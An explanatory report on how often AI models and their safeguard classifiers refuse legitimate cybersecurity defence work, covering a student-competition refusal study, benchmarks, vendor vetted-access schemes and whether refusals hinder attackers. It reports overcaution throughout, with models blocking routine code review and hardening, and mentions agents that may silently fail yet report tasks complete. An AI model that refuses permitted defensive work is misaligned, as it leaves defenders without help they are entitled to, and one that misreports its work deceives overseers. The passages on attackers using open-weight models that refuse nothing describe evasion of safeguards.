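These accounts show that models refuse legitimate requests, but not how often, because they all come from people who had a reason to complain. Developers rarely write about a model that reviewed their code without objecting, and even Ng says that his team routinely asks agents for security reviews. Several of the sources also favour open-weight models for other reasons. Hugging Face distributes them, and Ng campaigns for them in his letter.

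A model can also stop refusing a request within days. Understanding AI reports that Fable 5 once passed a journalist's question about what protein is to a weaker model, but answered the same question normally soon afterwards. Repeating Ng's request today may give a different result, which wouldn't show that Ng was wrong.

In a statement quoted in McGuire's *The Fable Debacle*, Anthropic describes its safeguards as "so strong that many users have complained that they are overly broad". The company meant this partly as evidence of the safeguards' strength, but it also acknowledges that there are many complaints. According to Understanding AI, Anthropic has told users that it is working to reduce false alarms. Neither Ng's letter nor the Estonian developer's post includes a reply from the companies about the case it describes.

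Anthropic and OpenAI offer looser safeguards to people who verify their identity. *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* reports that Hugging Face joined OpenAI's scheme after the attack. This may help next time, but the models Hugging Face named were Anthropic's, and the article doesn't mention a similar offer from Anthropic. The Estonian developer had looked at Anthropic's scheme and rejected it because it required an identity document and a wait of several days, with no guarantee of approval.

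Rob T. Lee, writing for SANS, a security training organisation, thinks such schemes aren't enough. He advises choosing and testing an open-weight model before an attack, because "an exception process is not a fallback; a tested model is". Lee helped write a study of the Hugging Face attack, which the company's own responders reviewed, so he is repeating the lesson they drew. The advice is still sensible, because a team that waits may discover during an attack that its model won't read the logs, and then have to learn how to install another one.

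TechTarget's *Security vendors turn to multi-model, open AI to bypass guardrails* (2026) reports that refusals are forcing security vendors to build products that can use several models, including open-weight models that the vendors run on their own machines.

Hugging Face, Ng's team and the Estonian developer each finished their work with an open-weight model from the GLM family, so these models complied with the requests and were good enough to be useful. None of the three reported a comparison with Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol on the same task, so it's unclear whether either would have done the work better.

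## How often do models refuse defenders, and what sets it off?

To measure how often models refuse defenders, researchers need requests that weren't chosen based on how models answered them. In *Defensive Refusal Bias* (2026), Campbell, Kale and colleagues at Scale AI, a company that supplies training data and tests for AI models, took their requests from a student competition. They know of no earlier count based on requests from a real event.

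### 2,390 requests from a student competition

In the National Collegiate Cyber Defense Competition, student teams keep live computer systems running while professional hackers attack them. The researchers analysed 2,390 requests that students wrote during the competition. The requests ranged from setting up a firewall to working out what a piece of malicious software does. Each had a single answer from one of three 2024 models: Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o or Llama 3.3 70B, an open-weight model from Meta.

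The models refused 291 of the requests, or 12.2%. Claude refused 19.5%, GPT-4o 10.2% and Llama 6.6%. Campbell and colleagues don't say whether all three models received the same requests, but their totals work out to one answer per request. Some of the difference in refusal rates may therefore come from what the students asked each model.

Refusal rates also varied by task. The models refused 43.8% of requests about system hardening (changing a system's settings to make it harder to break into), 34.3% of those about malware analysis, 22.7% about vulnerability assessment and 18.9% about incident response. They refused none about log analysis. The hardening figure is surprising because few security tasks are as purely defensive.

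The researchers conclude that models refuse most often where help matters most, but the way they sorted the requests weakens this conclusion. A program searched each request for keywords and assigned it to the first task that matched, in a fixed order with log analysis last. A student's request to search a log for traces of a break-in would therefore count as incident response, and log analysis included only requests with no keywords from the other tasks. The paper also doesn't give the number of requests for each task, so the 43.8% refusal rate could mean 7 refusals out of 16 or 70 out of 160.

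Campbell and colleagues mention comparing each team's refusal rate with its competition score, but they report no result. We don't know whether the refusals lowered any team's score.

### Words that sound like an attack

The study's main result concerns vocabulary. The researchers made a list of eleven words that attackers often use, such as "exploit", "payload" and "shell". The models refused 30.5% of the requests that contained at least one of these words and 11.2% of the others. Dividing the first rate by the second gives the headline figure:

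30.5 / 11.2 = 2.72.

The paper gives only percentages, so these counts are estimates based on the total of 291 refusals. The models refused about 36 of the roughly 118 requests that contained a listed word, and about 255 of the roughly 2,272 that didn't. If the words made no difference, a gap this large would turn up by chance less than once in a thousand times. The size of the effect is less certain because the first group had only about 36 refusals. Allowing for chance alone, the true ratio between the two refusal rates could be anywhere from about 2 to 3.7.

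Nearly nine out of ten refused requests in these counts contained none of the eleven words. A listed word does seem to make refusal much more likely, and Campbell and colleagues call this vocabulary the "dominant predictor" of refusal, but the words are too rare to explain most refusals.

It is also unclear how much of the effect comes from the words themselves. The researchers compared different requests by different students, although the abstract calls the requests without those words "semantically equivalent". Somebody who writes "payload" is usually asking about something closer to an attack than somebody who wants to open a port in a firewall, and a model could be reacting to that difference. An appendix describes a test of removing the attack words from refused requests, but the rewriting instructions printed there are to keep those words and remove only statements of permission.

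### When the user claims permission

In this study, the models refused 21.8% of requests that mentioned the defending team, the competition or some other sign of permission, compared with 11.6% of the rest. You might expect the opposite if models refuse because they can't tell defenders from attackers.

Campbell and colleagues suggest two explanations. Giving a justification may flag the request as sensitive and trigger closer scrutiny. Or the model may have learned to treat such claims as a warning sign, because people who try to trick models into helping with attacks often pretend to be security researchers.

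Another possible explanation is that people mention permission mostly when they expect their request to look bad, in which case the request itself would cause both the explanation and the refusal. To test this, the researchers had the statements of permission removed and kept the technical content. The refusal rate fell from 21.8% to 13.7%, which would be most of the gap.

This is the study's best evidence that stating permission does harm, but only about one request in twenty mentioned permission, so the fall amounts to roughly ten refusals. Models also don't always give the same answer twice, and the paper doesn't report any results from resending the original wording. In one place, it describes the rewritten requests as those that the models had refused. If the researchers retried only those, some would have succeeded the second time even with the same wording.

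The list of terms that counted as claims of permission was also loose. It included "competition", "our network" and "defender", so a question about Microsoft Defender, the antivirus program in Windows, would have counted.

The models refused half of the requests that had both an attack word and a sign of permission, compared with 28.7% of those with an attack word alone. But the 50% figure seems to come from just ten requests, so the real rate could be anywhere between about 20% and 80%.

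A small test outside security found a similar effect. In *Saying “for AI safety research” made models refuse more*, models refused the same 100 prompts for a harmless task more often when the user gave safety research as the purpose. Because the prompts were otherwise identical, the test avoids the problem of comparing different requests. This supports the Scale result, but doesn't show that the effect is the same size for security work.

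Campbell (2026), in *AI Safety as Denial-of-Service for Defenders*, adds that the models seemed somewhat more willing to help when a defender described an attack already under way. He gives no figures, and says the effect disappeared when the request also contained attack words or claims of permission. He argues that permission should reach a model as a signal from the surrounding system, not as text in the request. This seems right whether or not claims of permission backfire, because an attacker can type the same claim.

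The result could matter more for agents than for people in a chat. A harness normally gives each agent written instructions, which may well include a statement that the owner has approved the review. If such statements make refusals more likely, every task run with those instructions is more likely to be refused. A person can try again after a refusal, but Campbell and colleagues warn that an agent may fail silently and report the task as complete, though they didn't test any agents.

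### Similar meaning or a list of words?

The simplest explanation for these refusals would be that the models react to certain words. To test this, the researchers trained programs to predict refusals and gave each program different information.

One program received the request's embedding, a long list of numbers that another model computes from the text. Texts with similar meanings get similar numbers. Another program received only two facts: whether the request contained an attack word and whether it mentioned permission.

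The researchers scored the predictions by AUC, the probability that the program rates a randomly chosen refused request as more likely to be refused than a randomly chosen answered one. Random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect program scores 1.

| Information given to the program | AUC |
|---|---|
| Embedding and all labels | 0.842 |
| Embedding alone | 0.827 |
| All labels | 0.669 |
| Which model answered | 0.623 |
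| Attack words and stated permission | 0.572 |
| Type of task | 0.569 |

A request's embedding predicts refusals well, while attack words and claims of permission predict them little better than chance. Refused requests also tend to resemble each other. On average, the models refused 32.7% of the ten requests with embeddings closest to that of a refused request, compared with 12.3% of the ten closest to an answered one.

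Campbell and colleagues conclude that much defensive work falls in a region of meaning that the models have learned to place close to harmful requests. For example, a question about how a piece of malware survives a restart resembles a request for malware that survives one, however the user words it.

This is plausible, but the attack words were almost certain to score low, because only about an eighth of the refused requests contained any of the eleven. The words can't help predict the other seven-eighths. By the counts above, they would give an AUC of only about 0.54, even though they nearly triple the refusal rate. The test rules out a filter that uses just these eleven words, but a filter with several hundred words might still explain the result, because a text's embedding also depends on which words it contains.

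The type of task scored low as a predictor of refusals. It would have scored well if system hardening and malware analysis had produced most of the refusals, so most must have come from tasks with unremarkable refusal rates.

### What counted as a refusal

All these results depend on a program that identified refusals by searching each answer for typical phrases, such as "I'm unable to" or a reference to the model's guidelines. Three of the researchers also labelled 200 answers by hand, which provides a check on the program's accuracy.

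The program marked 100 of the 200 answers as refusals, the researchers marked 70, and they disagreed on 40. The program therefore marked 35 answers that weren't refusals and missed 5 that were.

Campbell and colleagues infer that their published rates are upper bounds, but the 200 answers behind that inference weren't typical of the whole set. The program marked half of them as refusals, compared with 12.2% overall. If the same error rates hold for all 2,390 answers, about 189 of the 291 marked answers were real refusals, and the program missed about 105 among the other 2,099. The total would then be 294, or 12.3%, so the overall rate could be about right even though a third of the marked answers weren't refusals. However, the estimate of missed refusals rests on five answers, so the true rate could easily be several points higher or lower.

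The errors could distort the comparisons more. The program counted phrases such as "potentially malicious" and "could be used for" as refusals, so an answer that fully explained a suspicious file and called it potentially malicious would have counted as a refusal. Such phrases are probably more common in answers about malware and exploits than in answers about firewalls, which would exaggerate the differences between tasks and the effect of attack words. The embedding test has the same problem because it predicts the program's labels.

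The program probably also missed most deflections, meaning vague advice that avoids the useful details. The paper says its refusals include these answers, but none of the phrases it lists would detect them. Campbell's own post counts them on top of the 12.2%, which fits the list of phrases better.

Some of the refusals may not have been mistakes. Campbell and colleagues treat all the requests as legitimate because the requests came from a competition for defenders. One request they print is for a program, meant for training competitors, that tries default passwords on every web application in a network. This may be innocent, but caution is reasonable when a model sees only the request.

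Even with these faults, the study is strong evidence that refusals of defenders were not rare in 2024. The refusal rate of roughly one in eight is better supported than the explanations for it, and the result about permission most needs a larger test.

### Pairing harmless requests with harmful ones

A common way to measure over-refusal is to pair harmless requests that sound dangerous with similar requests that are unsafe. Stanford AIMS Lab's *XSTest* page describes a set of 450 such prompts. A model is too cautious if it refuses both requests in a pair and too permissive if it answers both. This addresses the main weakness of the Scale study, because the paired requests share vocabulary. In the original test, two people and a model judged the answers, which is also more reliable than searching for phrases. But the set can no longer distinguish the best models from one another.

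Such pairs would be hard to write for security reviews because a defender and an attacker can send the same request. A researcher has to decide in advance who owns the code, as Scale did by taking its requests from a competition.

In May 2026, *RefusalBench* sent the same biology questions to 19 models, whose refusal rates ranged from 0.1% to 94.6%. The odds of a refusal were about 21 times as high through Anthropic's service as elsewhere. *RefusalBench* attributes this to how users reach the models rather than to the models themselves, partly because 99.8% of the Anthropic refusals had the same reason code. These rates don't apply to computer security, where Anthropic uses different rules. But they show how much a refusal rate can depend on the safeguards around a model, an effect the Scale study couldn't examine.

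### What newer models do

The three models in the Scale study have since been replaced, and companies now block requests differently. Sonnet 5.5, released in September 2026, is the first Sonnet model with cyber safeguards, according to *Anthropic releases Claude Sonnet 5.5 with the cyber limits it reserved* (Constantin, 2026). Claude 3.5 Sonnet's refusals therefore most likely came from the model's own training. With a current Claude model, a classifier may block the request instead, and it could be stricter or looser and react to different things.

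Anthropic reports on over-refusal in its system cards, which describe how it tested each new model. The June card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 reports very low over-refusal in areas such as user wellbeing and political bias. In July, Anthropic wrote that Opus 5 had among the lowest over-refusal rates of any recent model. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5, from September, says the model rarely refused benign requests.

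These results mostly concern ordinary requests on general topics, so they are compatible with the complaints about Fable 5, which came out the same summer. A model can answer nearly all such requests while its classifiers stop most security work. In the June card, Anthropic reports both that Fable 5 has a low over-refusal rate and that its classifiers hand cyber requests to the older Opus 4.8, so a security team that chose Fable 5 for that rate would have been disappointed.

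The card for Opus 5.5 is more relevant to defenders. Anthropic tested the model as an agent, including in Claude Code, and it helped with harmless and dual-use security tasks more often than any other model in the comparison, but it also refused malicious requests least often. Anthropic ran this test without the extra safeguards that customers encounter. According to the card, the company has temporarily given the classifiers in those safeguards a wider safety margin while it works to reduce their false alarms. Customers may therefore get more refusals from Opus 5.5 than the test suggests.

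Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) presents the Safety Index, an independent measurement launched on 1 December. The index combines the share of harmful requests a model refuses with the share of harmless ones it answers, and gives more weight to the refusals. It draws on five sets of tests, some of which concern hacking. It also distinguishes refusals by the model from requests blocked by the model provider's interface, which most complaints by defenders don't do.

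The testers reach commercial models through the companies' own services, with the safeguards in place, and run open-weight models without any separate classifiers. This is realistic, because an attacker who downloads a model can leave the classifiers out. But a difference in the index between a commercial and an open-weight model may therefore come from the safeguards around the models rather than the models themselves.

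For defenders, the main limitation is the choice of requests. The first version covers only harms that nearly everyone condemns and that have no legitimate use, along with harmless requests on the same subjects. Artificial Analysis left out areas where the right answer depends heavily on context. Requests to find flaws in source code clearly fall into that group, so a good score is little help in predicting whether a model will review the web shop's code.

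### Refusals in code review

None of the measurements so far specifically covers code review. The students in the Scale study were defending running systems, and none of the study's eight tasks consists of reading source code. Vulnerability assessment comes closest, but a request counted under that heading if it merely mentioned a CVE or a security scan.

In September, the same company launched a separate Cyber Index that does cover code review (Artificial Analysis, 2026). Models look for vulnerabilities in open-source code and, in two of the index's three tests, also repair them. One test has 120 tasks from all ten of OWASP's main categories, which include broken access control, the type of flaw on the invoice page. Another has 131 tasks involving memory errors. The testers never ask for a working exploit. The results list "safety blocks" separately from successes, so readers can tell whether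 a model failed to find the flaw or its safeguards stopped it from trying.

This is much closer to what defenders want to know, because every block in the index interrupts work designed to be defensive. But the index measures refusals for only one set of instructions and tools. A company that uses a different harness, or that also wants proof that an attacker could exploit each flaw, might see more blocks.

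The third test in the index comes from Vercel, a web hosting company. *DeepsecBench* (Ubl and Dodds, 2026) describes the original version, which measures how many of 231 known flaws a model finds in 50 files and the code they lead to. When Ubl and Dodds published it in July, they left out Fable 5 because the model "declines security work, including defensive tasks". This supports the complaints by Ng and others, since Vercel had a commercial reason to include the best-known model but could not get results from it.

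GPT-5.6 Sol, on the other hand, came first and found 71 of the 231 flaws. The same model stopped partway through the review of Ng's own project. It evidently doesn't refuse all searches for vulnerabilities, so something in Ng's request, his code or the later steps of his review must have made it stop. Ubl and Dodds don't report how often the models in their ranking refused individual files, and a refusal could easily look like a missed flaw.

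Their results also suggest how many flaws a defender might miss because of a refusal. Opus 4.8, which Anthropic offers as the replacement when Fable 5 refuses, found only 13 of the flaws. GLM 5.2, which several of the disappointed defenders used instead, found at most 20, and Kimi K3 found 34. On this test, a defender whose request Fable 5 refused would have done better with either open-weight model than with Opus 4.8, and better still with Anthropic's own Opus 5, which found up to 65.

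Some of this has already changed. According to Anthropic, Fable 5.1, released in September, allows users to look for vulnerabilities in source code, as Opus 5 already did. According to its card, its classifiers raise fewer false alarms than Fable 5's did at launch, though they still block some harmless work and intervene more often than Opus 5's. A refusal rate measured on one version in July could therefore be badly wrong for the next version in October.

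## How do AI companies decide what to block, and who gets wider access?

A model's refusal rate can change quickly because companies do much of the blocking outside the model, in systems they can adjust separately. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) calls its approach "defense in depth", which means using several imperfect safeguards so that an attacker has to get past all of them. Each safeguard can also block people doing defensive work.

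### What each safeguard looks like to the user

Anthropic and OpenAI use much the same layers, but a user experiences each one differently.

| Safeguard | What the user sees |
|---|---|
| Refusal learned in training | An ordinary reply that declines or offers something safer |
| Safeguard classifier | A notice or error message, sometimes partway through an answer |
| Fallback to a weaker model | An answer labelled with another model's name, or an offer to retry with one |
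| Account monitoring | Slower answers on every subject, or a temporary loss of access |
| Vetted access | Fewer interruptions, after a successful application |

Training mainly covers clearly malicious requests, such as OpenAI's example of stealing login details. Classifiers catch much more. In *I'm Sorry Dave, This Request Triggered Restrictions On Violative Cyber Content* (April 2026), Helton described asking Claude Code about new configuration options for Git, the standard program for tracking changes to code, and getting an error message about "violative cyber content" with a link to apply for vetted access. Google also works on such classifiers, and *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) studies ways to detect harmful requests to its Gemini models while people are using them.

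Anthropic's classifiers check everything the model reads, including files and search results, so the code under review can trigger a block. If the web shop's repository contained an old test with a sample attack, that file might trigger one even though the owner had asked only for a review. As CrowdStrike's *When AI Guardrails Expose Vulnerabilities* (2026) points out, a block can therefore reveal that something sensitive is present.

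After Anthropic's apps send a blocked request to a weaker model, the conversation stays with that model. According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models*, a user who switches back may trigger the same block because the original request is still in the conversation. OpenAI also rerouted some requests automatically in early 2026, but for GPT-5.6 it lets the user choose whether to retry with a faster, less capable model.

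OpenAI also looks at an account's recent activity. If it includes many security requests that look risky, OpenAI may temporarily run extra checks on everything the account sends to the stronger GPT-5.6 models, including questions unrelated to security. The checks can be more disruptive for companies that connect their own software to OpenAI's specialised security models. OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks* says the company may suspend access, and mentions a seven-day period that customers can appeal to shorten. If a customer hasn't given each of its users a separate identifier, one user's activity can get the whole organisation cut off. A harness that searches thousands of files overnight could plausibly look suspicious.

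In early 2026, OpenAI's *Cyber Safety* announced a plan to replace most account-level checks with checks on individual requests. That would be fairer to defenders, whose jobs require them to send many security requests. The later rules for GPT-5.6 still use both kinds of check.

### Where Anthropic draws the line

OpenAI describes its blocking as a precaution. Fortune (2026) reported that when OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex in February 2026, it had no "definitive evidence" that the model could fully automate cyberattacks. But the model was the company's first to be rated "high" for cybersecurity on its own risk scale, so OpenAI added its most extensive safeguards to date.

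Anthropic's more detailed account of what Fable 5's classifiers block, and why, sorts security work into four groups. Anthropic prohibits work that helps attackers far more than defenders, such as writing ransomware or sabotaging a power supply. It also blocks "high-risk dual use" work, including exploit writing and penetration testing (an authorised attempt to break into a system), although security professionals do this work every day. It allows some "low-risk dual use" work and blocks a large fraction of the rest. Benign work should get through, including secure coding, fixing known flaws, analysing logs and responding to an attack. If a classifier caused the blocks that Hugging Face ran into during its investigation, they were mistakes by this definition.

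Searching code for flaws falls into two of the groups. Anthropic considers the search low-risk if other widely available models or tools could find the flaw, and wants to block it if only Fable could. This is sensible because an attacker gains little from Fable when a free tool finds the same flaw. Anthropic's example is Log4Shell, a notorious vulnerability from 2021. A model that could have found it before anyone else would have been dangerous, but every scanner detects it now.

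Nobody knows how hard a flaw is to find until somebody has found it. A request to review the web shop would be worded the same way whether the review might turn up the invoice flaw, which many models can spot, or a flaw that only Fable would notice. A classifier therefore has to predict the difficulty from the request or wait for the answer and cut it off. Such cutoffs may explain some of the complaints about models that find something and then stop, though no published case confirms this.

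Anthropic also knowingly blocks requests that are probably harmless, to make it less likely that a dangerous one gets through. It calls this its "safety margin". For Fable 5, Anthropic made the margin much larger than in any earlier release. It expected this to frustrate users, but did so anyway so that it could make the model's other abilities widely available. After the American government's export controls in June, it trained another classifier, which flags harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging.

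Anthropic's billing rules suggest that in September, false alarms were still more common in security than in other fields. The company charges for requests that its biology classifiers block before the model answers, but not for security requests blocked at that stage. It explains that it charges for the biology requests because biology is among the fields with its lowest false-alarm rates.

The requests that get blocked differ by model. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5* explains that Opus 5 and 5.5 will scan source code for flaws, but may hand over to another model when asked for exploits, penetration tests or searches for flaws in compiled programs, which computers can run but people can't easily read. The rule about compiled programs may work as a rough test of ownership, because a program's maker has the source code and an outsider often doesn't.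 This test doesn't work for open-source software, because everybody has access to the code.

### Judging the request and ignoring the reason given for it

A list of permitted and forbidden tasks gives no guidance on requests it doesn't cover. In February 2026, Linder and colleagues proposed rating every request on five properties, based only on what the user asks the model to do. They ignore the user's stated purpose because anyone can invent one. In one of their tests, three leading models refused a request but complied with another that asked for the same actions after a different introduction.

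To develop the framework, security experts wrote and rated harmless, dual-use and malicious requests. When two requests looked alike but seemed to deserve different answers, the researchers adjusted the definitions until the two received different ratings.

The table applies the five properties to two requests about the web shop. The first asks for a review of the shop's code for common flaws, and the second also asks for a working exploit for anything the review finds. Linder and colleagues published the two ratings for contribution to an attack, and rated a very similar code review as "quite common". The other ratings are estimates based on their definitions.

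| Property | What it measures | Review | Review and exploit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contribution to an attack | How much of the attack the model would carry out | Minimal | Meaningful |
| Risk | How much harm the attack could do | Low to medium | Low to medium |
| Technical complexity | How much expertise the answer contains | A few years' experience | From a beginner's to an expert's, depending on the flaw |
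| Defensive benefit | How much the answer could improve security | Significant | Significant |
| Frequency among legitimate users | How often defenders make such requests | Quite common | Occasional |

The two requests get the same risk estimate because both could lead to the same break-in. They also get the same estimate for defensive benefit, because the second includes the whole review and the exploit would help confirm the findings. Technical complexity raises both estimates, since a more expert answer gives more help to an unskilled attacker and also to a shop owner who can't afford an expert.

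The framework doesn't prescribe where to draw the line. The strictest of the researchers' sample policies allows a request only if its risk is low and its defensive benefit is at least moderate. On the estimates above, that policy would treat the two requests the same way, allowing both if a leak of the shop's invoices counts as low risk and refusing both if it counts as medium. To allow the review but refuse the exploit, a company also has to use the contribution rating, which would put the line roughly where Anthropic has it for Opus 5.5.

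The experts mostly agreed in their ratings of contribution, but Linder and colleagues call the frequency ratings highly subjective and recommend replacing them with real usage data. They also leave open how software would assign the ratings automatically, as a company with millions of users would need it to. Because the framework rates one request at a time, it can miss an attack split into many small, harmless-looking steps.

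A more serious objection is that a request's content doesn't show whether the sender is an owner or an intruder. Somebody who has stolen the web shop's source code can send the same review request as the owner and get the same ratings, so any policy that blocks the thief also blocks the owner. The frequency rating doesn't solve this, because it measures how common a request is among defenders, and a thief can send a request that defenders often make.

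Linder and colleagues accept this and suggest giving more freedom to users who have verified their identity. The five ratings would still be useful, because a company could set a different limit for each level of verification. Anthropic reached a similar conclusion about penetration testing and exploits, where "what separates the legitimate case from the harmful one is context". It planned to block such work on Fable 5 until it had better ways to limit access to people it could trust.

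### Anthropic's and OpenAI's schemes

Vetted access supplies some of that context through the user's account, so it doesn't depend on a claim of permission in the request. Such claims may even make refusals more likely. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Expands Cybersecurity Program Before Deploying New Models* reports that OpenAI launched Trusted Access for Cyber in February 2026 with automated identity checks and later added more tiers. The program is now called Daybreak, with tiers named Blue and Red. Anthropic started its Cyber Verification Program in April and split it into three tiers in October.

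The table shows the main rules in early December 2026, from the help pages of Anthropic and OpenAI.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Without approval | Reviewing code, patching known flaws, sorting security alerts | Threat modelling, reviewing and patching code |
| First tier | Defense Access: confirming flaws, analysing malware, responding to attacks | Daybreak Blue: sorting flaws, checking patches, analysing malware, responding to attacks |
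| Higher tiers | Red Team Access: penetration testing and exploits. Specialized Access: the same for critical infrastructure | Daybreak Red: advanced security assessments and vulnerability research. GPT-6 Cyber needs separate approval |
| Individuals | First tier only | First tier only |
| Identity check | Photo ID and possibly a live selfie | Identity verification and a physical security key |
| Target waiting time | Two days for the first tier, two weeks for the second | None given |
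| Data retention | Required, with an exemption for some organisations | No automatic right to zero retention |

The web shop's owner doesn't need approval to ask either company's models to look for the invoice flaw and repair it. Approval matters more for the step in between, when the model confirms that the flaw is real. Anthropic lists "validating exploits" among the tasks that may need approval, so the Estonian developer may have needed it to prove the flaw was real, but not to make the one-line repair.

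Some uses remain off limits even after a user is approved. Anthropic bans extortion, mass destruction of data, denial-of-service attacks (which overload a system until it stops working), physical damage and election interference in every tier. It also bans any request with a stated malicious intent, though this will mostly catch careless attackers. OpenAI said it would keep blocking credential theft, malware deployment and attacks on other people's systems for users with vetted access to GPT-5.5.

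Organisations go through more checks than individuals. A company that applies to Anthropic provides its legal name, address and registration number, describes its security work and confirms that it has certain protections in place. A company that applies to OpenAI fills in a form and verifies the business through Persona, an identity-checking service, before OpenAI does its own review (OpenAI's *Enterprise Daybreak onboarding*). A large contract doesn't guarantee access.

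Anthropic may turn down an organisation for reasons unrelated to its competence. Under the October version of its rules, Anthropic considers the laws where the applicant operates and whether somebody could force the applicant to hand over its access. It is also more cautious about organisations that work mainly for the military, intelligence agencies or the police. The US government takes part in reviews for Specialized Access. These rules may reduce the chance that a hostile state gets a powerful model, but a hospital or small security firm can't do much to meet them if its country's laws count against it.

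Approval still doesn't prove that the code belongs to the user. For Red Team Access, Anthropic requires a company's own testing team to confirm that someone with authority over each system approves the test in advance, but this relies on the applicant's word. An approved user could also review stolen code. Vetting makes that less likely because the AI company knows who the user is, can withdraw access and, where it keeps the data, can review past use.

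### Google's scheme

Google has been more selective. In July 2026, it announced Gemini 3.5 Flash Cyber, a model for finding and patching flaws, and limited it to governments and trusted partners because the technology is dual-use, according to *Google Released Gemini 3.5 Flash Cyber AI* (Paganini, 2026). *Google Holds Back Gemini 3.5 Flash Cyber as CodeMender Enters Preview* (TechRepublic, 2026) reported that Google had published no criteria for choosing them at the time.

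Google's *Proactive cyber defense for governments and enterprises* introduces the Fairwind Program, which gives advanced Gemini models to government agencies, security companies and selected customers of its cloud service. Google DeepMind's *Fairwind Program* requires each organisation to limit access to its own security, incident response or penetration testing teams, and to track what they do with it. Organisations apply through their Google Cloud account team, and Google runs background checks on applicants. This process suits a bank with a security department, but a volunteer who maintains an open-source library probably has no account team.

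### What users object to

Applicants often complain about delay, but the wait depends a lot on when they applied. Anthropic's target was seven business days in October, but by early December, soon after techtipsy complained about the wait, it was two days for Defense Access. Approval can be faster, and AppSec Santa (2026) describes a researcher whose work Claude blocked in the morning and who had approval that afternoon. Red Team applicants wait longer, and Anthropic warns that demand has pushed their reviews past the two-week target. Two days is reasonable for a planned audit but too long during an attack, so a team that might need access should apply in advance.

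Users also object to how much they have to disclose. Techzine reports that, under Anthropic's general policy on identity checks for consumers, the company may store a scan of the ID, a photo or video of the user and a template of the user's face. The Estonian developer also worried about a product's confidential code, and complained that applicants give up any exemption from data retention. That is only partly true, because an organisation whose exemption covers Anthropic's Fable or Mythos models can keep it. Others have to let Anthropic retain their data. Anthropic says it needs the data to detect misuse, but in a security review the data may include a list of unrepaired flaws in the customer's own product, which the customer would not want a third party to hold. Anthropic plans to let eligible organisations store the data in cloud systems they control.

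Both companies warn that approved users may still get refusals. Some of these have an administrative cause. OpenAI leaves Daybreak off by default, so an administrator has to enable it, and in the Codex coding app the user must also switch it on for the request. Anthropic's business customers usually have to assign the access to particular staff. If an organisation exceeds the number of users allowed in a higher tier, all of its workspaces lose the access until it is back under the limit. An approved defender who still gets refusals may have a settings problem, which is hard to tell apart from an overcautious classifier. OpenAI distinguishes between blocks by its systems and refusals by the model, and says approved users can encounter both.

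Other approved users have lost their access altogether. In *Trusted Access for Cyber disappeared from my account*, a user on OpenAI's forum describes receiving a welcome email, using Daybreak Blue for a day and then finding the account unverified. In *Daybreak Blue/TAC access lost due to confirmed technical issue* (2026), another user reports a similar loss on 19 August. OpenAI has since acknowledged that it removed access from some individual accounts after correcting a fault in its verification process. It apologised and asked those users to apply again, with no guarantee of approval. Forum posts can't show how many people this affected. OpenAI's support staff can't overturn a failed identity check or explain the reasons for it.

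Small teams face the most obstacles. OpenAI doesn't accept individual applications for Daybreak Red, and Blue doesn't reduce refusals on its newest models, GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol, so a freelance researcher can get looser safeguards only on older models such as GPT-6 Sol. Anthropic is more open to individuals, who can apply for Defense Access and use the same models as the higher tiers, including Mythos 5.2. But penetration testing requires Red Team Access, which only organisations can apply for. A small testing firm without an accreditation, a recent CVE credit or similar proof needs at least two certified testers and a year in business, which rules out many people who work alone.

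The rules also restrict work for clients, which is how many small security firms earn their living. Anthropic requires separate approval for every service a firm offers. OpenAI excludes customer work from Daybreak and refers firms to a separate partner programme. Both companies have made some allowance for defenders with little money or staff. Anthropic accepts open-source maintainers as individuals, and OpenAI's *Apply for Daybreak access credits* offers subsidised access to maintainers, non-profits and operators of critical infrastructure, though approval isn't guaranteed.

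The web shop's owner may not fit any of these groups. Anthropic describes Defense Access as suitable for security teams, researchers and employees who regularly do security work. A shop's only programmer does security work between other jobs, perhaps a few times a year. The programmer could still apply as an individual, but would have to think of applying before a model stops halfway through a repair.

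## Do refusals hold back attackers more than defenders?

When a model refuses to continue halfway through a repair, the programmer has to apply for approval or find another model. Attackers who are refused can skip the application and try another model, so critics argue that safeguards do more harm to defenders than to the people they are meant to stop.

In *The safety penalty*, a post for Cisco Talos, Bianco (2026) makes the fullest argument that refusals hold back defenders more than attackers. Attackers can pick a model that doesn't refuse them, and the best of these models have nearly caught up with the restricted ones. Most security teams can't run a large model themselves, so they rely on models hosted by a few companies. When a safeguard blocks such a team, an analyst has to do the work by hand, while the attacker loses nothing. Bianco calls this the "safety penalty". He thinks it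 was worth accepting a few months earlier, when the restricted models were much better than the alternatives.

Hugging Face made a similar point after the July intrusion. It didn't yet know which model was used in the attack, but it noted that no usage policy had limited the attacker, while safeguards had blocked its own investigation. Ng, in *When Guardrails Go Wrong*, goes further and argues that open models make everyone safer. He compares a language model to a hammer, whose manufacturer can make it only so safe because the harm depends mostly on who uses it and how.

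None of these critics wants to abolish refusals. Ng wants models to refuse clearly criminal requests. Bianco writes in a Cisco Talos newsletter that he isn't opposed to guardrails but wants each organisation to set its own. The dispute is mostly about dual-use work and who sets the limits.

### Can attackers get a model that doesn't refuse?

Refusals can hold back attackers more than defenders, but in tests of three Chinese open-weight models they did little or nothing to prevent offensive use. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports a test by SaferAI, a safety non-profit, in which GLM 5.2 refused none of the offensive hacking tasks. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), by two government bodies that test AI models, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) and the American CAISI, found that Kimi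 K3's safeguards didn't stop it from trying to write exploits and attack a simulated network. DeepSeek V4-Pro sometimes refused in AISI's own tests, but this barely slowed the testers down.

The number of attackers who have switched to such models is much less clear. Bianco writes that after AI companies banned state-sponsored groups, the groups moved to models on their own machines, but he gives no source. The move would make sense, since the maker of an open-weight model can't see what they use it for or take it away.

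### How good are the models that attackers can download?

A small model can look surprisingly strong at code review, the task closest to checking the web shop. Nohl's *Beyond Fable*, published by SRLabs, compared four models on two web applications, a financial dashboard with about 150 source files and a voting program with about 85. Two of the models ran on a laptop. Each uses only three to four billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training) at a time, and Nohl assumes that leading models have about 100 times as many.

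| Model | Where it ran | Findings, financial dashboard | Findings, voting program |
|---|---|---|---|
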